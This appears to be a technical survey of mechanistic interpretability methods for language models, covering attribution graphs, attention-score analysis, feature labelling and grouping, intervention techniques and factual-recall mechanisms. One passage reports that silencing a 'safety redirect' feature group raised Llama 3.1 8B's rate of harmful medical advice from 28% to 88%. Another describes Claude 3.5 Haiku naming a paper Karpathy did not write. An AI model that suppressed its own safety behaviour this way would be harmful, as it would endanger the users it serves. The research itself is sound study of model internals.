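The second search works only if something has already labeled "Sally" as an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues traced this label to other heads, which attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". In these heads, the query features represent a first name, and the key features represent a title that comes before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The heads write a feature at "Sally" meaning that the previous token was "Aunt", and a later group of heads searches for that feature. The standard graph shows neither the label's role nor the search, because the label affects where the later heads attend,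 not what they copy.

To test this, the researchers chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and changed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads computed their attention scores. They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally". When the researchers removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

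They had to change fewer than half as many heads when they held the attention of all the other heads fixed. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate when one head stops attending to "Sally". Behaviours may also be spread across heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained features that copy information between tokens, and when they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

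### How the model checks the colour of a banana

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues looked for signs that the model first retrieves "yellow" and then compares it with the color in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

The researchers found two sets of heads that attend from the colour word back to "banana": concordance heads, which attend when the two fit together, and discordance heads, which attend when they don't. Pairs of banana and yellow features raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores, and pairs of banana and red features do the opposite. The concordance heads turn information from "banana" into a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes", while the discordance heads turn it into a feature for discordant statements, which leads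 to "No".

The comparison therefore happens in the attention score. A graph with fixed attention shows features at "banana", many of them generic noun features, contributing to one result in the first case and the opposite result in the second, but it doesn't show why the results differ.

In the yellow version, the researchers amplified one "red" feature and suppressed one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer, although turning "No" into "Yes" took more scaling than the reverse. The same heads distinguished a correct sum from an incorrect one. These results are good evidence that the heads check whether things match, but weaker evidence that the model never retrieves "yellow",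 since the SAEs could lack a feature for that step.

### From one prompt to a general rule

A list of feature pairs explains one attention score on one prompt, and generalising from it to other prompts can be wrong. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Based on the feature pairs from individual examples, the head appeared to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cut-off that the feature pairs had not shown.

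Luger and colleagues also returned to a head from Kamath and colleagues' work on multiple choice. There, features at the end of the prompt that represent being about to answer matched "correct answer" features at the right option, and moving the "correct answer" features to another option shifted the model's choice. But none of the texts on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. Its broader role seems to be finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. This is their best guess, and they do not have a description precise enough to test on every example.

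"Correct answer" features can't fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions. The blog post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* compares prompts that put the question first with prompts that put the options first. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so when the options come first, the model can't identify the correct one while processing them. The post reports that Llama 3 models seem to use a similar mechanism for both orders. This evidence covers only the heads that affect the output directly, so it doesn't rule out a role for such features in question-first prompts.

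Kamath and colleagues note a more general limit of their method. It explains an individual attention score, but how much attention a token gets depends on how its score compares with all the others. A token may get most of the attention because features lower the other tokens' scores. The method computes these negative contributions, but a researcher has to search for the important ones by hand.

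Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, directly include the competition between tokens for attention. They split what each earlier component writes into separate directions that a head can read, then remove the most important contributions one by one, recalculating the full softmax each time, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. In GPT-2 small, they found that one head uses different information depending on the order of two names in sentences such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". When the answer is the second name of the pair, as here, the head relies on a signal meaning "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, it relies on more general signals about sentence structure. The same head with the same output can thus be part of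 two different procedures. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma 2 2B passed a basic test of whether their descriptions were better than chance.

Position also affects where heads attend, though Kamath and colleagues left it out of their account of "Aunt Sally". Lee and colleagues studied prompts that say which of several boxes holds which object, then ask for the box with the jam. Some heads in Llama 3.1 8B attend to the right box based partly on the object's identity and partly on its place in the order. Swapping either kind of information between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Part of the attention score on their example prompt came from neither identity nor position.

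### Copying a name from the prompt

Feature pairs describe individual heads, but do not show which layers a model needs to copy a name. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. They put 100 famous names into five short prompts, such as one stating that Einstein is the speaker's friend and then asking for the friend's name.

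Their first method lets the last token of the prompt, where the answer will appear, read the name only within a chosen window of layers:

1. Run the prompt up to the start of the window and record the vector at the name's position.
2. Insert that vector in a second run, let the last token attend to it within the window, and record the last token's vector at the end of the window.
3. Insert the last token's vector in a third run, where a placeholder replaces the name, and let the model finish its answer.

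No window in the first half of the model produced a correct answer. In the second half, the success rate peaked around layer 20, fell around layer 24 and rose again near the end. The best 12-layer windows succeeded almost every time. These results cover only one-token names and exclude cases in which the model failed once the other words could no longer attend to the name.

The second method sets chosen attention shares to zero after the softmax and leaves the rest unchanged. Blocking attention to the name in eight consecutive layers did little or no harm in the first half of the model and the most harm in the same two groups of late layers. Late layers are therefore necessary for copying the name and, in the cases tested, sufficient.

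He and colleagues stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name but let the last token attend to everything. Surprisingly, the model then gave another name for the same person almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompts, it often failed completely. Given a list of apple, mouse, Nobel and flute, it answered that the person was "Mouse". In those two prompts, the last token's attention to the name had dropped sharply in late layers. Restoring that attention to its original strength made the model name the right person in almost every case. Letting the other words attend to the name in only two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, also helped a lot.

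These words could have held a copy of the name, so the researchers blocked the last token from attending to the name and let it read only the other words. Nearly all the answers were wrong. The other words mostly affect *where* late layers attend, much as the label on "Sally" does, although this study did not identify the features responsible. Someone who follows only the copied information would see a late edge from the name to the answer and miss the earlier layers' contribution. But a researcher who saw the model fail after blocking the other words might wrongly conclude that those words stored the name.

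The experiments cover one model and only names already in the prompt. They don't cover recalling a fact about a person, which also requires attention to help extract the fact from what the model has stored. A description that follows a name may hold a second copy of it. Without access to the name itself, the model recovered it noticeably more often when the researchers added a fitting description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", though it still usually failed. A wrong profession didn't help, and "a human" barely did.

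## Naming, grouping and testing the steps in a graph

A pruned attribution graph can still contain hundreds of features, each identified at first only by its layer and index number. To reach a claim such as "Dallas features activate Texas features, which promote 'Austin'", a researcher has to name the features, group those that play the same role, and test the proposed steps by intervening on the original model. Naming and grouping depend heavily on judgement.

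### Naming a feature

Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, the output words it promotes, and the features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues found two kinds easy to name. Input features, common in early layers, respond to a particular word or a few closely related ones. Output features, common in late layers, promote a particular word and get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to name. Ameisen and colleagues trusted human labels more than automated ones, but found that even imperfect labels revealed a lot of structure.

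A feature's top passages can mislead researchers about what it represents. Arithmetic makes such mistakes easier to catch, because researchers can check a feature on every two-digit sum. From the passages alone, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature was for sums that end in 5, because of what came next in the text. The feature was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, so they had confused the input to a step with its result. Other features seemed to respond to only a few inputs because those inputs were common in the dataset. Few other subjects allow such a complete check, and the researchers expect labels to be worse there.

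One remedy is to try the feature on more prompts. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) studied a Gemma 2 2B feature that is active on the last word of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". On five related prompts, the feature was most active on "is", "the" or "as", whichever came just before "capital", so they named it "say capital". Judged by the first prompt alone, it would look like a detector for "is".

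The usual evidence also covers only the token where the feature is active. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this leaves out, using MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. After the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were increasingly insufficient to explain why a neuron was active. Neurons also affected predictions at later tokens, and more than half the time the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token.

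### Grouping features into supernodes

A supernode is a group of features that a researcher treats as one concept, like the three "digital" features in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by the text they respond to, their effects on the output, or their edges, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. Their supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name. They tried clustering features by decoder vector and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent the groups were, leaving readers to judge.

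The edge from a source group *S* to a target group *T* is a weighted average:

edge(*S* → *T*) = Σₜ *f*ₜ (Σₛ *A*ₜₛ) / Σₜ *f*ₜ

Here *A*ₜₛ is the share of target feature *t*'s input that comes from source feature *s*, and *f*ₜ is the share that comes from outside *t*'s group. Features that receive most of their input from their own group therefore get less weight.

The choice of groups can change the story. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets 10% of its input from a Dallas feature, 10% from a Texas feature, 50% from a feature for cities in Texas, and the rest from elsewhere. The feature for Texan cities is active on "Dallas" and is also about Texas, so a researcher could reasonably put it in either group:

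| Group that includes the "Texan cities" feature | Dallas group → "say Austin" | Texas group → "say Austin" | Apparent algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.1 | 0.6 | Dallas, then Texas, then Austin |
| Dallas | 0.6 | 0.1 | Mostly a shortcut from Dallas to Austin |

The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Both rows have the same features and edges, and the computation appears as a shortcut in one and as two steps in the other only because the researcher grouped the features differently.

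### Automating the labels and groups

Annotating one graph by hand can take an experienced researcher one to two hours. Three recent projects automate the work, and they differ mainly in how they define similarity between features.

The simplest grouping method relies on written descriptions of the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature using five passages and the output words the feature most promotes and suppresses. The model then used the descriptions of the 50 most influential features to propose groups, and sorted the remaining features in batches. Finally, it merged groups or dropped irrelevant ones. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

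Birardi and Paulo group features by comparing how they respond to varied prompts. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. Fixed rules then sort each feature into one of four roles: responding to one word, responding to a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relation, or promoting an output word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. They tuned the rules' thresholds by hand on a few graphs and did not measure how much the results depend on them.

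To compare features, ADAG calculates how much of each feature's activation on each prompt comes from each input token, and how much the feature contributes to each likely output word. Comparing these values for two features gives an input similarity *a* and an output similarity *b*. ADAG sets negative similarities to zero and combines the two as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is −0.5, the result is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.2. Features that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore tend to be put in different groups.

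With 64 groups, a number the researchers chose by hand, ADAG put almost no pairs with wholly opposite output effects in the same group, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But its silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones, was only 0.19. The boundaries between groups are evidently loose. (These groups contained the model's own neurons, since ADAG doesn't need transcoders.)

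Automatic groups and labels score about as well as human ones for readability. Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human annotations of 15 graphs. Given a group's description, a language model had to pick out the one member among ten feature descriptions, and then the five passages among ten that activate a member:

| Groups | Correct feature | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
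| Automatic, from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the automatic groups because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. The second test uses actual text, and its result is a tie.

Arora and colleagues scored labels by how well a language model could use them to predict a group's measured inputs and outputs. On eight human-made groups, an expert's labels and automatic ones did about equally well for inputs (average correlations of 0.779 and 0.774). For outputs, the automatic labels did better (0.812 against 0.648). But the automatic system wrote 20 candidates for each group and kept the highest-scoring one, which probably explains some of its advantage.

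A group of features with a common theme may not be a step in the computation. Patel and colleagues' method groups features without using their layer, position or edges. It found a group for the unstated intermediate answer in 97 of 100 two-hop questions, but its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show the known structure.

Labels can also suggest the wrong effect. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that got Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice in 28% of responses. Silencing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this rate to 88%, as the label would suggest, although about a fifth of the responses were incoherent. But silencing a group labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate to 0%. The label suggested that the rate would rise, and so did a correlation across 150 variants of the prompt, in which harmful advice was rarer when this group had a higher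 attribution score.

### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo tested their groups by trying to change the model's answer to a specific alternative. They suppressed the features for one entity, such as Indiana and its capital, and amplified those for another, such as Minnesota. As controls, they did the same with random features from the same layers and with the most influential features regardless of label. The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer:

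| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels carry information about what the features do. But the researchers tried seven combinations of features for each pair, at several strengths, and counted a success if any of them worked. Some successes may come from amplifying only the features that promote the new answer, which would be weak evidence for an intermediate step.

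The swap test gave nearly the same result for two very different groupings. For the Dallas question, a published human annotation has 21 features in five groups, while the automatic method put 458 features in eight groups. Swaps from the other 49 states succeeded 38 times with the human groups for Dallas as the target and 40 times with the automatic ones. A successful swap therefore doesn't show that a grouping is the only reasonable one.

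In three of the four kinds of question, random control features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. Damaging the model in almost any way can make the right answer less likely, but it rarely produces a specific new answer, such as the capital of Minnesota, so the test has to require one.

### Ways of changing a feature

Ablation removes a feature's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on unrelated text. Reversal multiplies the activation by −1. Activation patching copies in a value from another run of the model, usually on a prompt that differs in one respect, such as "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". If patching only the features for the state changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", that would be much better evidence than a drop in the probability of "Austin".

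Cross-layer transcoders complicate all of these interventions because a single feature writes to several layers. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to the output of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 may add its 1 because of what layer 2 wrote. If a researcher adds 1 at both layers while the model runs, layer 3 still adds its own 1 in response to the change at layer 2. The intervention then counts the feature's effect at layer 3 twice, giving 2 instead of 1.

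Constrained patching avoids this:

1. Choose a range of layers.
2. Take the MLP outputs from the original run, and change each one in the range by the amount that the feature's new value implies.
3. Hold those outputs fixed, and let the model compute normally after the last layer in the range.

The disadvantage is that a fixed MLP output can't respond to changes in its input. If a researcher changes a layer-1 feature and the range ends at layer 5, features at layer 3 may change, but the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 stay the same. A longer range includes more of what the feature writes but blocks more of the later effects that the researcher wants to observe. In the acronym graph, "Analytics" mostly acts through groups at layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing it to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended further.

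Iterative patching instead recalculates the features within the range after each change. This captures the change's effects on later features in the range, but errors can build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activity.

### What would confirm or refute a step

Suppose a graph suggests that A activates B, which activates C. As in the acronym tests, the method almost guarantees that B will fall when a researcher suppresses A. If the patching range ends at the layer where B reads, the fall is certain. The informative part is what happens to C and the output:

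| Intervention | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress A | B and C both fall | Fits the chain, but A may also reach C another way |
| Suppress A | B falls, C does not | Counts against the step from B to C, unless something compensates |
| Suppress A, hold B at its original value | C does not fall | A affects C through B |
| Suppress A, hold B at its original value | C still falls | A also reaches C by another route |

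In practice, tests are often less precise. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole supernode and checked only whether later groups and outputs moved in the expected direction. They also tried several ranges of layers and typically used the one with the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse, since a graph predicts the effect of every feature on every other.

The interventions also held attention fixed, as in the graph, so the tests can't detect effects that come from changing where heads attend. In the "Aunt Sally" example, removing the label that marks "Sally" as an aunt's name would seem to make no difference, because later heads would keep copying "Sally".

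Birardi and Paulo let attention change during their swaps. This makes a successful swap more convincing, because the method of calculation doesn't force any part of the result, but it makes a failed one harder to interpret. They suspect that some swaps failed because attention was fixed in the graphs but not in the interventions.

### How well graphs predict interventions overall

Individual case studies may be unusually favourable, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the relative change in each later feature. They compared these changes with each pair's influence in the graph, counting indirect paths. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence and no effect, or the reverse.

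Graphs are therefore fairly good at ranking which features affect which. But the comparison doesn't distinguish positive from negative effects, and it includes direct edges, which the intervention is almost certain to confirm. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports similar accuracy in a related test on an image-generation model.

Another check compared the local replacement model, which the graph describes, with the original model. The researchers made the same change in both and recorded how the activity at each later layer differed from an undisturbed run. One layer after the change, the two models' responses were recognisably similar but far from identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two responses of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of exactly 0.4.

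The differences compound over later layers. The direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalising numbers cause much of the error in size. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results, though their error started lower and then grew slightly faster. Compounding error is a particular problem for claims about multi-step computation, because a longer chain has more layers over which the stand-in and the model can diverge.

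### When other components compensate

Even an intervention on the original model can mislead. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. If removing a feature barely changes the answer, the model may not have used it, or other components may have compensated for the loss.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure the compensation as the difference between the expected and the actual drop in score. For example, if an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found compensation on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes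 the score rose after the ablation.

Some compensation comes from normalisation, without any other component reacting. Removing a vector usually shortens the residual stream, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate this may account for 30% of the compensation they measured.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the rest may not be a reaction either. They studied four models judging statements as true or false. In each one, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing this signal, the researchers varied it on a scale λ, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Within that range, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

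contribution = *own* + γλ

Suppose *own* is 1 and γ is −3. In the undisturbed model, the component contributes −2, so it opposes the right answer. At λ = 0, it contributes 1, so it supports the right answer. The component follows the same rule throughout, but a researcher who saw only these two points might conclude that a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights.

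Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. This is good evidence that much apparent compensation on this task was already present in the intact model. It is less clear how common counterweights are in general, because the study covers a single task and the researchers chose components whose output words concern truth or falsehood. The researchers attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two studies used different interventions.

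Compensation is a particular problem for attribution graphs because they have no node for a backup feature that becomes active only after an ablation. Suppressing several features together can reveal a backup if the researcher knows which ones to include.

### When an intervention leaves the natural range

Setting a feature or neuron to zero may give it a value it never takes in that context. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, 4 is the neutral point and 3 corresponds to λ = −1. Zero corresponds to λ = −4, which is far past the value for the false statement, and the straight-line rule stops holding at that distance. Setting the neuron to its average is closer to neutral overall, but can still be extreme for a particular pair of statements if the neuron's two values are close together.

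Transcoder features raise a similar problem. Many are at zero most of the time, so ablating them is often a mild change, but their activations are never negative. Reversing an active feature therefore always gives it a value it can't normally have. Ameisen and colleagues used negative values because setting features to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. When they added features that were absent from a prompt, they often needed activations well above the usual level.

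Such changes can activate what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways, parts of the model that are inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but affect its behaviour under an intervention. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, but through a route the model doesn't normally use. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to study it by adding pathways to real models. The added pathways have no effect on the test prompts, and the researchers know which interventions activate them, so they can measure how well different methods detect the problem.

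It helps to try several intervention strengths, because weak interventions can miss a real step and strong ones can create a false one. Birardi and Paulo started by amplifying features 20-fold, a common setting for single features, but found that most of their successful swaps used factors near 2.4 or 6.9. Larger factors sometimes overshot the new answer and disrupted the text. A result is more convincing if it also appears at activations the features reach on ordinary prompts, and if random features from the same layers don't produce it at the same strength.

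## Entity resolution and factual recall

When a model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the answer has to come from its weights, because it isn't in the prompt. The model first has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan", since many other people share each name. Entity resolution is combining the tokens of a name into a representation of one particular person or thing, and factual recall is producing a stored attribute of that person or thing. Researchers had worked out a likely sequence for these steps before attribution graphs existed, so the graphs can be compared with that earlier work.

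### The three-stage account

The proposed sequence is:

1. Early attention layers bring information from the earlier tokens of a name to its last token, here "Jordan".
2. MLP layers at that position add attributes of the person, such as his sport and his team.
3. Later attention heads carry the requested attribute to the end of the prompt.

Much of the early evidence for the second stage comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Its method, causal tracing, adds noise to the embeddings of the name so that the model no longer predicts the right answer. It then restores one piece of activity from the undisturbed run and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the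 city of" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the whole layer-15 vector at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves from a name in the prompt to the answer in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the name over a window of layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which state what the prompt is asking for, cut it by 35–45% in earlier layers. The request therefore seems to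 reach the last token before the information about the person does.

They also converted the vector at the name's last token into words, using the map that normally produces the model's output. At layer 40 of GPT-2, "Iron Man" gave words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical name also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The conversion is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the difference between the MLP and attention effects is large.

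The third stage selects an attribute as well as moving it. In 68.2% of the queries given to GPT-2, the answer was the top-ranked word in at least one attention layer's output at the last token. At the name's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. In about 30% of these extractions, the weights of at least one attention head directly linked the name to the answer, so attention layers seem to store some facts too.

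Researchers studied the first two stages more closely in Pythia 2.8B by tracing how the model retrieves the sports of 1,500 athletes. For two-token names, the first two attention layers combine the tokens, and the next five MLP layers look up the sport, which a linear readout can then recover. The researchers mostly failed to find out how those five layers work. The readout's accuracy improved steadily throughout the layers, which is evidence against the hypothesis that the first few give each name an arbitrary code and the rest look the code up. Under that hypothesis, the readout should do no better than chance until the lookup begins.

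They suspect that there may be little more to understand, because no rule connects athletes to sports, and one player's sport is almost no help in predicting another's. A model that has memorised such a list may have no meaningful steps between the name and the sport for features to reveal.

The roles of attention and MLP layers in factual recall may also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies causal tracing to a range of models. Early MLP layers mattered in GPT and LLaMA models, as in earlier work. In a small Qwen model and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, early attention layers mattered more, and the researchers conclude that these layers store the facts.

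Another explanation is that early attention matters because it assembles the name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) offers this explanation for a similar effect in GPT-J. Holding GPT-J's attention outputs at the name in their corrupted state made little difference to the recovery, which suggests that attention was not doing the recall. The same kind of test had little effect in Qwen. Choe and colleagues concluded that the test was too weak and set attention outputs to zero instead, which did disrupt recall. But zeroing the outputs would also keep the model from assembling the name, so the result fits both explanations.

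### Reading a name layer by layer

Vocabulary readouts work poorly in the early layers, where entity resolution should happen. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) instead have the model describe its own activity. They run the model on a name and record the vector at the name's last token after some layer. They then write a second prompt that lists three other names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. When the model runs on this prompt, they replace the placeholder's vector with the recorded one and let the model write a description.

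For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B gave roughly these descriptions:

| Layer the vector came from | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title for queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

The last token of the name is "Wales", and the early descriptions fit that word alone. Every layer or two, the vector incorporates earlier tokens, until it identifies one person. The descriptions for "Alexander the Great" follow a stranger sequence, from Great Britain to the Great Depression to Alexander.

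Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated this with 400 names and compared the descriptions with Wikipedia's. Similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. The fall may be an artefact of the method, because the original placeholder stays in the layers below the replacement and can affect the text that follows. Descriptions of obscure names were much worse than those of famous ones.

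Patchscopes can overstate what a vector contains, because the layers after the replacement continue to process it and may retrieve additional facts. The layer-6 vector in the example is evidently enough to identify Diana, since nothing else from the original prompt could reach the second run. But later layers in that run could have retrieved the fact of her marriage, so the test doesn't cleanly separate resolving a name from recalling facts about the entity.

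### Michael Jordan's sport

The Michael Jordan prompt was the earlier example of parallel paths, where a "sport" path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and a name path starts from "Michael Jordan". The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied completes the prompt with "basketball" at 65% probability. In their attribution graph, the "sport" path raises the scores of "basketball", "football" and other sports, while the name path raises the score of "basketball" and lowers that of "football".

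Neither path needs to feed the other for both to matter. The following example uses invented scores and assumes that there are only three possible answers:

| | Basketball | Football | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the "sport" path | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Score from the name path | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Probability with both paths | 94% | 2% | 5% |
| Probability without the "sport" path | 50% | 1% | 50% |
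| Probability without the name path | 49% | 49% | 2% |

The "sport" path can't distinguish between sports on its own, nor can the name path distinguish between facts about Jordan, but adding their scores identifies Jordan's sport. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) similarly describes factual recall in general as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the right answer.

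The interventions fit this picture. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the group at the start of each path, which had comparatively little effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features between the name and the answer also had a large effect on the score for "basketball". This second result is better evidence for an intermediate step, because it shows that the answer depends on those features, not only that the name activates them.

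However, both the graph and the interventions hold attention fixed, so the two paths would look independent even if "sport" affected the answer by changing where heads attend. This matters because, in the three-stage account, the request helps determine what the later heads extract from the name. There is some separate evidence for independence in Pythia 2.8B, where the sport-extracting heads attend to an athlete's name and extract the sport even when the prompt is a request for something else.

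As in the acronym graph, direct edges through attention heads alone also link both the "Michael Jordan" and "sport" groups to the answer. The edge from the name means that the heads' weights do part of the conversion from Jordan to basketball, much as Geva and colleagues found. A summary that goes from Jordan to basketball features to "basketball" leaves this out.

The graph shows less about entity resolution. The "Michael Jordan" group contains features that respond to "Michael", a layer-1 feature that already responds to the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to Jordan along with unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because they all contribute information about Jordan at the same position. This makes the diagram readable but merges the first two stages of the account into one box. The graph shows that recognition starts very early, but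 not which features link the two common names to one person.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A model can recognise a name and still lack the requested fact. Researchers used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles this. When asked in the usual chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, it guesses pickleball.

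The difference seems to come from the "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any chat-style prompt activate them, so Haiku declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them more strongly. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for his name activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The path that retrieves basketball can then determine the reply.

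The researchers tested this by changing the features' activity. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the diagram probably covers only part of the mechanism.

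The same features may explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made Haiku decline to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to switch off the default refusal, even though Haiku couldn't retrieve a correct title. The "known answer" label is therefore a little misleading, because these features can be active when the model can't retrieve the answer.

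### How many layers a fact needs

The three-stage account does not specify how many layers the second stage takes for a single fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) measures this in LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). It tests each model on 2,000 prompts that the model answers correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

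The first experiment tested how early the model can stop processing the name. An operation called locking copies the vectors at the name's position after one layer into all later layers. If the model still answers "German", the later layers didn't need to process the name further. The earliest layer that passed this test was 4.61 on average in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 layers or more.

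They then searched for the layers that the model needs before that point, using an operation they call isolating:

1. Run the model on a matching prompt with a different answer, such as one about Bill Gates, and record the vectors at his name.
2. Choose a set of layers, called a path, for the Merkel prompt. Feed the embedding of her name into the first layer of the path, and feed each layer's output directly into the next layer of the path.
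3. At the layers in between, put the Gates vectors at the name's position, so that any token attending to the name there reads about the wrong person.
4. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers.

The search starts from the embedding and always jumps as far ahead as it can. In the Merkel example, a jump to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but a jump to layer 4 works, so layer 4 joins the path. From there, the search can jump to layer 8. Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path, meaning that every layer in it is necessary, though a shorter path may exist.

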